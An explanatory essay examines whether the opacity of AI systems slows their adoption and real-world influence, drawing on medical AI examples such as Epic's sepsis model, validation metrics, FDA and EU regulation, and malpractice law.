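# Whether opacity slows the conversion of AI capability into real-world power

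## What opacity is, and the claim that it slows deployment

An AI system is opaque when the people who use or oversee it cannot tell why it produces a given output. A loan officer sees a credit score, or a radiologist sees a box around a shadow on a scan, but neither can follow the calculation behind it. Some forecasters argue that hospitals, banks and government offices will not rely heavily on systems they cannot understand, so even very capable AI will gain real-world influence slowly.

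Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did, and that it will spread slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Part of their reasoning is that models have to be tested before a hospital, for example, can rely on them. The more complex and less intelligible a model is, the harder it is to anticipate all the conditions it should be tested under. In a mild example, the early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

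Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large American vendor of hospital record software, sold the tool. It looked accurate in internal tests but did far worse on the wards, where by their account it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so in testing the model's predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors are hard to catch in complex models that use whatever data is available.

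They also point to the methods institutions use. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor et al., 2023), an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues, identified 47 cases of "predictive optimization", in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes decisions about that person based on the prediction. The cases include tools that score defendants, borrowers and job applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most such applications use decades-old statistics, mainly regression with a small set of hand-picked inputs, and that none use modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models.

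That pattern fits the claim, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. People's futures are hard to predict by any method, and if a complex model scores barely better than a regression, nobody has much reason to buy it, whether or not it is opaque. Wang and colleagues list the Epic tool under "limits to prediction". None of their seven objections to such systems is opacity itself, though one, that people cannot properly contest the decisions, comes close.

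Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, also claims that opacity slows deployment, though his view of the future is very different. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use AI because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage assessment, he added, the obstacle is the law, which requires lenders to explain their decisions. In the same essay, he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible as soon as 2026 or 2027, so a person can believe that opacity slows deployment and still expect very fast technical progress. Amodei asserts the effect without measuring it, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because Anthropic hopes to sell better-understood models to industries that need explanations.

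*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy paper from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that AI that is not always reliable and secure may not be widely adopted in high-stakes settings, and proposes research into how models work as part of the solution. But reliability and opacity are different properties, and a buyer may care a lot about one and little about the other.

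### Complexity, secrecy and lack of training

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article that later writers still build on.

A large language model is opaque because it is complex. Its makers can inspect all of its billions of numbers and still not know why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

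Even a very simple model can be opaque if its developer keeps it secret. The opacity of the first version of Epic's sepsis tool was largely of this kind, which makes the tool an awkward example for the argument that uses it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a penalised regression with static coefficients, which is a weighted sum of facts about the patient, with fixed weights. Anyone with the list of weights could have seen that antibiotics were an input, but Epic sold the model as a proprietary product. The second version, from November 2022, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and would be much harder to follow, even with full access.

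A system can also be opaque because its user lacks technical training. A ward nurse may not understand a complete regression formula that the hospital's statistician can read in a minute. Training does not always help, though. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that some models are understandable in principle but opaque in practice, because no expert has time to trace so many connections or because the developer retrains the model every few weeks, before experts can finish reviewing it. They describe other models as opaque in principle, meaning that nobody, including the developers, is in a position to understand them.

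A contract or a law can end secrecy, and a course in statistics can help the nurse, but neither remedy does much about complexity, the kind of opacity most closely tied to the abilities of modern AI. A prediction that opacity will slow *advanced* AI is therefore a prediction about complexity, and evidence from a secret regression bears on it only indirectly.

A hospital doctor may be unable to say why a tool flagged a particular patient, yet know very well how often the tool is right. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) distinguish opacity in use, which is the practical inability to know the reasoning behind a specific result, from judging the tool as a whole by its method, data and measured performance.

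### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they argue that capability does not turn into power by itself. Developers invent a method, companies make products from it, people and firms adopt the products, and use then spreads through society (diffusion). In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a "long causal chain" between capability and impact, and they expect impacts to stay gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

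For a single hospital tool, converting capability into real-world power takes five steps. Somebody builds a model, an institution adopts it, people act on its output, the institution keeps it, and finally the institution authorizes it to act without waiting for a person. Opacity could affect every step, and not always by slowing it.

Opacity may even help at the building stage, because developers who do not have to keep a model readable can use whatever method scores best. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) says that governments widely deploy black-box systems, despite the difficulty of governing them, because they perform better on images, text and other data with very many variables.

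The argument about testing applies to adoption. A 2021 editorial on the Epic tool, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, called logistic regressions "relatively straightforward" and warned that hospitals may be unable to validate more complex tools on their own patients. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) mentions other hurdles for buyers, including clinical training requirements and legal liability. In medicine, these create high barriers even for systems that outperform people. A transparent tool would surely face some of them too.

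Once a hospital has an AI tool, its staff still have to act on the output. Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use AI in three departments of a large American hospital. In all three, the tools often disagreed with the doctors' first judgments without giving reasons, which left the doctors less certain than before. Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently worked the AI results into their diagnoses, which took scarce time because they had to relate the tool's findings to their own. In the breast cancer and bone age departments, doctors either ignored the output or accepted it without much reflection. Ignoring the output slows AI's influence, while accepting it unexamined, a habit called automation bias, speeds it up. The study covered only one hospital and had no transparent tool for comparison, but it is enough to show that it isn't obvious whether opacity increases or reduces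 the use of AI.

Whether people keep using a tool depends on what happens when it goes wrong. Staff who could repair a faulty formula may have to abandon a faulty black box, or they may never notice the fault. But people can sometimes detect a fault without seeing inside the model. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model after a 2021 study and a series of news reports. The study measured how well the model's scores matched patients' outcomes, which researchers can do with any model, however opaque.

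The last step is giving a system authority, and opacity ought to matter most here. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The error does little harm while a guard still has to look at the footage, but if the same system is in a weapon that engages targets by itself, there may be nobody in a position to stop it. Operators also cannot easily rule out such errors beforehand, because they do not know which errors to expect. Wood and Rebera nevertheless argue that people with good judgment and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it, so they do not recommend abstaining.

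AI forecasters care about this chain for two reasons. The first is takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world or far exceeding people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff, largely because they expect delays in the later links. The second is the threat model, a step-by-step account of how AI could cause large-scale harm. If one of those steps is people giving an AI system real power, a persistent reluctance to trust opaque systems would obstruct that step.

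### The measures, on an invented ward

Suppose a hospital group runs a sepsis tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will develop sepsis. The tool gives each patient a risk score and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No alert | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the tool catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 200, or 20%. A nurse on this ward therefore answers four false alarms for every real one, although the tool catches most cases of sepsis.

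AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 50 sick patients with each of the 950 others makes 47,500 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in which the sick patient has the higher score. If there are 40,375 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

A tool can have a good AUROC and still send mostly false alerts. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, and the tool were just as good at telling sick patients from well ones, it would send 8 correct alerts and about 167 false ones. Its positive predictive value would fall below 5%, while its AUROC would stay at 0.85. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about real sepsis data, where incidence changes the positive predictive value but not the AUROC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) add in *Performance evaluation of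 predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUROC is high enough to prove a model useful. Their example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

The choice of test patients also matters. Internal validation uses patients from the same population the developers used to build the model, while external validation uses patients from another place, period or setting and is usually the harder test.

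The override rate depends on the staff as well as the tool. Suppose the clinicians dismiss 150 of the 200 alerts, an override rate of 75%. If 145 of those were false alarms, the clinicians were right to dismiss nearly all of them, but they missed 5 real cases. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts, such as warnings that a patient is allergic to a drug. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Doctors can evidently reject many warnings even when they understand the basic logic behind them.

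### The comparison that would test the claim

Both opaque and transparent tools fail, so a list of failures proves little. The claim needs evidence that an opaque tool fares worse than an equally accurate transparent one. For example, two tools on the ward above might each send 200 alerts, of which 40 are correct. One is an interpretable model, a points score that a nurse can add up by hand, and the other is a neural network that shows only a number. If clinicians override 75% of the alerts from both, opacity has no effect at that link. If they override 75% from the interpretable model and 90% from the neural network, the 15-point difference is a fair first estimate of opacity's effect. The same comparison works for the share of hospitals that buy each tool, or that still run it five years later.

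"Equally accurate" has to mean the same sensitivity and positive predictive value at the hospital's chosen threshold. An equal AUROC is not enough. Without this condition, the comparison can mislead in either direction. If black boxes perform better, institutions may buy them despite their opacity, and raw adoption figures will hide any deterrent effect. If an opaque tool is inaccurate, its failure can be mistaken for distrust of black boxes when users are reasonably reacting to bad predictions. Other causes could also make a tool fail even if everybody understood it. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a 2026 preprint on clinical AI, lists the usual explanations for failed adoption as staff resistance, gaps in training and poor model quality, but attributes it to decisions that hospitals make before deployment.

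An opaque model with an explanation added afterwards does not count as a transparent tool, because the explanation describes one way the model might work rather than how it actually works (*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026).

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises a 2019 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that, with some extra work and a good deal of subject knowledge, developers can generally build interpretable models about as accurate as opaque ones. This would make matched pairs generally possible, but the claim is disputed. Where Rudin is right, an institution that refuses black boxes can get nearly the same capability from an interpretable model, so its refusal changes which model it uses more than how soon it benefits. Refusal causes real delay only where no interpretable model comes close. Large language models are the obvious case, and nobody has an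 equally capable transparent model to compare them with.

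## Arguments and legal rules on using systems nobody can explain

Opacity could slow an institution's adoption of AI for three reasons. Its staff cannot test a system for conditions they have not thought of, its professionals have to justify their decisions and may have to answer for them in court, and its regulators may demand explanations. Philosophers and doctors have argued about testing and justification for years, but mostly about whether hospitals should use opaque systems. Forecasting whether hospitals will use them also requires knowing how many people accept these arguments, because a bad argument can delay a technology as much as a good one if enough people believe it. Regulators' demands are easier to check because the rules are public.

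### Testing for conditions nobody foresaw

Nobody knows what an opaque model relies on, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about testing, a careful hospital will either test such a model for longer or keep it away from serious decisions.

*The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for sorting patients with lung infections that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The asthmatics in the data had done well, but only because doctors treated them intensively, and the model had no information about treatment. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would probably have made the false rule look correct. If the model had been a points score, a doctor would have seen that asthma lowered the total, and objected. Quinn and colleagues add that even when a black box fails visibly, it can be impossible to find the cause.

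The philosopher Alex John London answered this kind of worry in 2019 by comparing AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of use nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his examples before arguing against him.

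The comparison with aspirin is a good argument against banning opaque systems, but it is weaker as a forecast. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on how local staff order tests and fill in records. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about another hospital for a model than for a drug. However, drug companies have to run trials even when they understand how a drug works. Similarly, a hospital with access to the weights of Epic's first sepsis model would still not have known how well the model worked on its own wards. Hospitals need most of the testing either way, so only the extra testing that a black box requires counts as delay from opacity. That extra testing may be small for a tool with one narrow task, but people can ask a chatbot about anything, so far more unforeseen conditions can arise.

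A track record can replace some of this testing. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows how it works. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that a citizens' jury study supports this view, since its participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other settings. Later hospitals can also rely on the record of early adopters, so this source of delay should shrink over time unless the developer keeps replacing the model. But the record needs to include patients' health as well as diagnostic accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues object that a model can beat specialists at diagnosis without making patients any healthier, because that depends on what doctors and patients do with the diagnosis.

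### Justifying a decision, and answering for it

Doctors owe patients reasons for medical decisions, and colleagues or a licensing body may ask for them too. A doctor who cannot see why a system recommended an operation cannot give those reasons, and may ignore the system or use it only when it agrees with a decision already made. Quinn and colleagues consider it an ethical requirement of the profession to defend medical decisions in terms people can understand.

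Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, take this duty just as seriously, but they think doctors also have a duty to use opaque systems. They assume that AI will eventually outperform the best doctors. They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's reading, so the specialist should likewise follow a system that outperforms specialists. One of their examples, a deep-learning system for eye disease, made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. The gap narrowed considerably when the doctors could also see patients' histories and notes.

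A doctor who follows an AI system nobody can explain cannot share its reasoning with the patient. Bjerring and Busch think this conflicts with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together, and they do not try to resolve the conflict. Professional duty can discourage doctors from using such a system or encourage them to use it. If the system is clearly better than doctors, a doctor who ignores it will have to justify that decision.

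Human experts cannot fully explain themselves either. Zerilli and others, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes that electroconvulsive therapy is highly effective for severe depression, although nobody knows how it works. Bjerring and Busch reply that in many cases the opacity of AI differs from the ordinary opacity of medicine.

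A hospital can question, retrain or dismiss a surgeon, and she can lose her licence. This difference between a surgeon and an AI model surely matters to the hospital, but it concerns accountability rather than understanding. A vendor could offer some accountability by contract, for example by agreeing to pay for its model's errors, without making the model any easier to understand.

Under American malpractice law, a doctor generally has to act as a competent colleague would have acted, which doesn't require understanding how every tool works inside. While few colleagues use a system, a doctor who follows it against normal practice and harms a patient is in a weak legal position. The safe course is to follow the system only when it agrees with normal practice, which gives it very little influence. Once the system is part of normal practice, a doctor who ignores it may be the one at risk. Liability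 therefore deters the earliest users most, whether the new system is a neural network or a points-based score.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely. The added liability falls on the manufacturer, not the doctor, so it may raise the price of opaque tools more than it discourages their use.

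### Explaining the black box, or replacing it

Hatherley and colleagues doubt that an institution can do much to avoid these problems by adding a post hoc explanation to an opaque model, partly because the user cannot easily tell how closely the explanation matches the model's real calculation. They imagine a program that highlights the parts of a breast scan that most influenced a high-risk rating. Even if those parts look relevant, a doctor who disagrees with the rating has little reason to accept it. Quinn and colleagues go further and argue that if the explanation were adequate, nobody would need the underlying model.

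In a 2021 article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that these methods could help developers find faults in a model, but could not reassure a doctor about an individual patient. They recommended thorough validation instead. On this argument, a hospital should wait for that validation rather than for better explanations. Whether explanations change what doctors do is a separate question that needs experiments.

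Cynthia Rudin argues for building interpretable models instead. Many of her colleagues believe there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which the American defence research agency DARPA stated as fact when it announced its explainable AI programme in 2016. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and weaker for raw images and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing. A hospital can therefore probably avoid opacity in a sepsis score with little loss of accuracy, but probably can't do the same in software that analyses scans.

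How much a doctor wants an explanation also depends on what the tool is for. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews by Cai and others in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious regions, which they would then examine themselves. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and colleagues think that where doctors prefer systems they can understand, even out of prejudice, developers have good reason to supply such systems even if they are somewhat less accurate, because a more accurate system does no good if doctors avoid it.

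### The American test of an independently reviewable basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment. The developer must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

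This last condition is the closest thing in American medical law to a requirement that AI be intelligible. The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show the results of clinical studies. The software should also warn the user when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The FDA wants this background "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary".

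A developer could supply nearly all of that for a neural network that nobody can explain, so the condition mainly addresses secrecy. In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the options. The program still fails the condition because the doctor cannot tell which information it uses, whether the developers kept their test data separate from their training data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

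Developers can supply the missing information about inputs and data by disclosing it. Complexity is a problem only for identifying the key variables, and a developer might meet that requirement with a post hoc list of influential variables. The guidance sets no standard for how faithful such a list must be. A program that fails the condition can still reach the market, but it counts as a device, so the developer has to take it through FDA review.

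The condition makes no difference for many hospital tools. The FDA treats any program that analyses a medical image as a device, however simple the program is. It also treats software that alerts staff to sepsis or stroke as a device, because they don't have time to review the basis of an urgent alarm. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, and notes that it gets worse under time pressure. This concern is the opposite of the reluctance that would slow AI down.

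The rules became looser in 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the version of 6 January with the 2022 version. A later version made only slight corrections. In 2022 the FDA counted any risk score for a specific disease as a device. It has now deleted that statement and chooses not to enforce device rules for some scores. A program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid oversight, but one that predicts an event within 24 hours cannot. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers in the field, thought the 2022 disclosure requirements "virtually impossible to meet". They read the new ones as less detailed and call this a welcome change for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets.

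### What the FDA accepts as proof

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the advisory firm IntuitionLabs. The agency authorised 226 of them in 2023, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Radiology devices made up 76% of the list at the end of 2025, and 135 of the 181 devices with decision dates in the first half of 2026.

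Interpretable models are weakest at reading images, so one would not expect this pattern from a regulator that resisted opacity. But the list exaggerates radiology's share of hospital AI, because software that reads images always counts as a medical device, while a transparent tool that works from patient records may not need authorisation and so may never appear on the list. The FDA also warns that the list is incomplete.

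IntuitionLabs reports that 96.7% of the AI devices authorised up to 2023 took a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In a review of 691 devices, only 1.6% cited data from a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. London could defend aspirin and lithium by pointing to decades of use in patients, but most AI devices, opaque or not, reach the market with much less evidence of benefit.

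The FDA does insist on performance tests. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review if the manufacturer already had a clearance for a similar product. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency replied that over several years it had put on hold every application it later cleared under one product code, each time for reasons that included deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many of these manufacturers had an earlier authorisation.

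The petition had also argued that radiologists readily notice when such software goes wrong, because they see the images too. The FDA disagreed, noting that a doctor often cannot tell a true finding from a false one on a screening mammogram without a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America also objected to the petition, saying that failures of radiology AI "may be silent" and show up as missed findings or late diagnoses. These are good reasons not to rely on doctors to catch the software's errors. Both bodies wanted somebody to measure the software's performance before it reached patients, rather than a requirement that doctors be able to follow how it works.

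In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system, now called LumineticsCore, that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and makes a screening decision without a doctor reading the images. Letting AI make the decision is the last step between capability and power, though this task is very narrow.

Frequent retraining is a harder problem, because a track record for one version may not hold for the next. The FDA's procedures assume a device that stays largely unchanged. But since 2022 the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a plan for future changes along with the device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The plan describes each modification and how the manufacturer will test it. Once the FDA has agreed to the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. By IntuitionLabs' figures, 30 of 295 AI devices cleared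 in 2025 had such a plan.

### Disclosure rules for health records

A separate American rule covers predictive tools that come with electronic health records. The federal office for health information technology, ONC (2024), revised its certification criteria for "decision support interventions" in January 2024. Companies with certified software must give users details of how developers built, trained and validated the predictive tools they supply. The industry calls these details a "model card". Certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

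This is another rule against secrecy. It might have revealed that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, but a vendor can fill in a model card for a neural network without making the network's reasoning any easier to understand.

The same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed on 29 December 2025 to abolish the model card requirement as part of a wider deregulation (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). It took comments until 27 February 2026 and in August 2026 still presented the change as a proposal. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that the office made the proposal because nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful and because the White House wanted less regulation of AI. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises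 developers to keep their model cards until there is a final rule.

If hospitals were refusing tools for lack of information, vendors would have a commercial reason to publish model cards even without a rule. Whether vendors keep publishing them after a repeal would be a fair test of how much buyers care.

### Europe's duties on transparency and oversight

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output, disregard it when necessary and stay alert to automation bias. Most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device counts as high-risk.

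Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to listed uses, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient would have no right under this article to an explanation of what software detected in a scan.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. How strict they are will depend on how standards bodies and courts interpret "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13. A strict reading could limit the use of complex models, while under a loose one, good instructions and published accuracy figures would be enough, much as in the United States.

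Nobody can yet observe the Act's effect on hospital devices, because its high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. Europe also has no public database comparable to the FDA's list, according to MyBusinessFuture's *1,451 AI-Powered Medical Devices Cleared in the U.S*, which will make it harder to see whether the Act slows anything down.

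### What opacity costs under these rules

American law mostly accepts proof of performance in place of an explanation. It does not bar opaque medical tools, and it places extra requirements on them only in a narrow class of cases. The table compares how the FDA's guidance treats two equally accurate programs, a simple published formula and a neural network that shows only its result.

| What the program does | Published formula | Neural network that shows only a result |
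|---|---|---|
| Analyses a scan | Device | Device |
| Alerts staff to sepsis | Device | Device |
| Gives advice directly to patients | Device | Device |
| Gives doctors non-urgent advice from patient records | Can be exempt | Device |

The neural network is at a disadvantage only when it gives doctors non-urgent advice, because its vendor then has to go through a review that the other vendor can skip. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, the median traditional 510(k) review took 170.5 days in that quarter, and two devices that needed new categories took 328 and 485 days. Collecting the evidence takes more time and money. But the vendor may be able to avoid the review by disclosing the inputs, the test data and the most influential variables, so the requirement burdens secrecy more than complexity.

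A delay of several months, or even two years, is much too short to account for the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take. Reviewers may ask harder questions about a complex model than about a simple one, an effect the table would not show. Still, the regulator authorised 335 AI devices in one year, so it does not seem to be withholding authorisation until devices can be explained.

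Generative AI could be an exception. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service, although in March the agency gave "breakthrough" status, which brings priority review, to one that talks to patients. The Service notes that such devices may invent content, behave differently in different settings and be trained on opaque datasets. It does not blame opacity for the lack of authorisations, and some developers may have kept to administrative software, which the law does not count as a device. But the FDA's method depends on measuring performance at a defined task, so it suits a program that looks for bleeding on a brain scan much better than one that will answer any question a patient types.

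## Validation studies of hospital prediction models

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and by 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using it. That year researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

### Version 1 at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the hospital treated a score of 6 or more as an alert. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents.

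Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases and sent alerts on 6,971 patients in all. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore caught 843 of 2,552 cases, or 33%. Its positive predictive value was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

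Even that overstates how much the alerts could help, because doctors were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the tool, and that Michigan's threshold was low. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. That is true, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would have been just as low.

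### How antibiotic orders inflated the results

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had built the model on patients whom hospitals billed for sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The two sides had defined sepsis differently, and Singh thought Epic's definition wasn't the one that matters to patients, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

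The antibiotic input made this worse, because a regression gives a positive weight to anything more common among patients with the outcome. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 2.30 the patient's score rises, partly because of the order, and at 2.55 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the criteria will count a correct prediction with 25 minutes' warning, even though the score gave the doctor no warning. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs.

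*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores like the one at 2.30, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

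| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also looked at each kind of order separately. Accuracy fell furthest, to 0.53, when they kept only the scores from before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when their suspicion is strong. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data probably encodes clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

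The drop may also have occurred because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 when clinicians began to act and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore compared patients with similar amounts of data. The model still did worse before treatment, although the gap shrank as the records got fuller. Leakage probably caused a large part of the drop, but not all of it.

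### One formula, different patients and definitions

The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments there. Only 7.6% of alerts preceded sepsis within six hours, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers suspected that their patients, most of them Hispanic or Black and many of them poor, differed from the people Epic had built the model on. They also used a different definition of sepsis. The time window mattered too, because the positive predictive value rose from 7.6% to 31% when they counted sepsis at any point in the visit.

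Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters that compared the performance of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, had the two lowest AUROCs, and a hospital where only 4% had sepsis tied for the highest.

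This pattern is plausible because in a hospital full of very ill people, patients without sepsis look much like patients with it, which makes them harder to rank by risk. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one hospital group when they tested version 2. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

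The mix of patients can also change at a single hospital. In April 2020, within about a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) name the changed mix of patients as one possible cause of the excess alerts.

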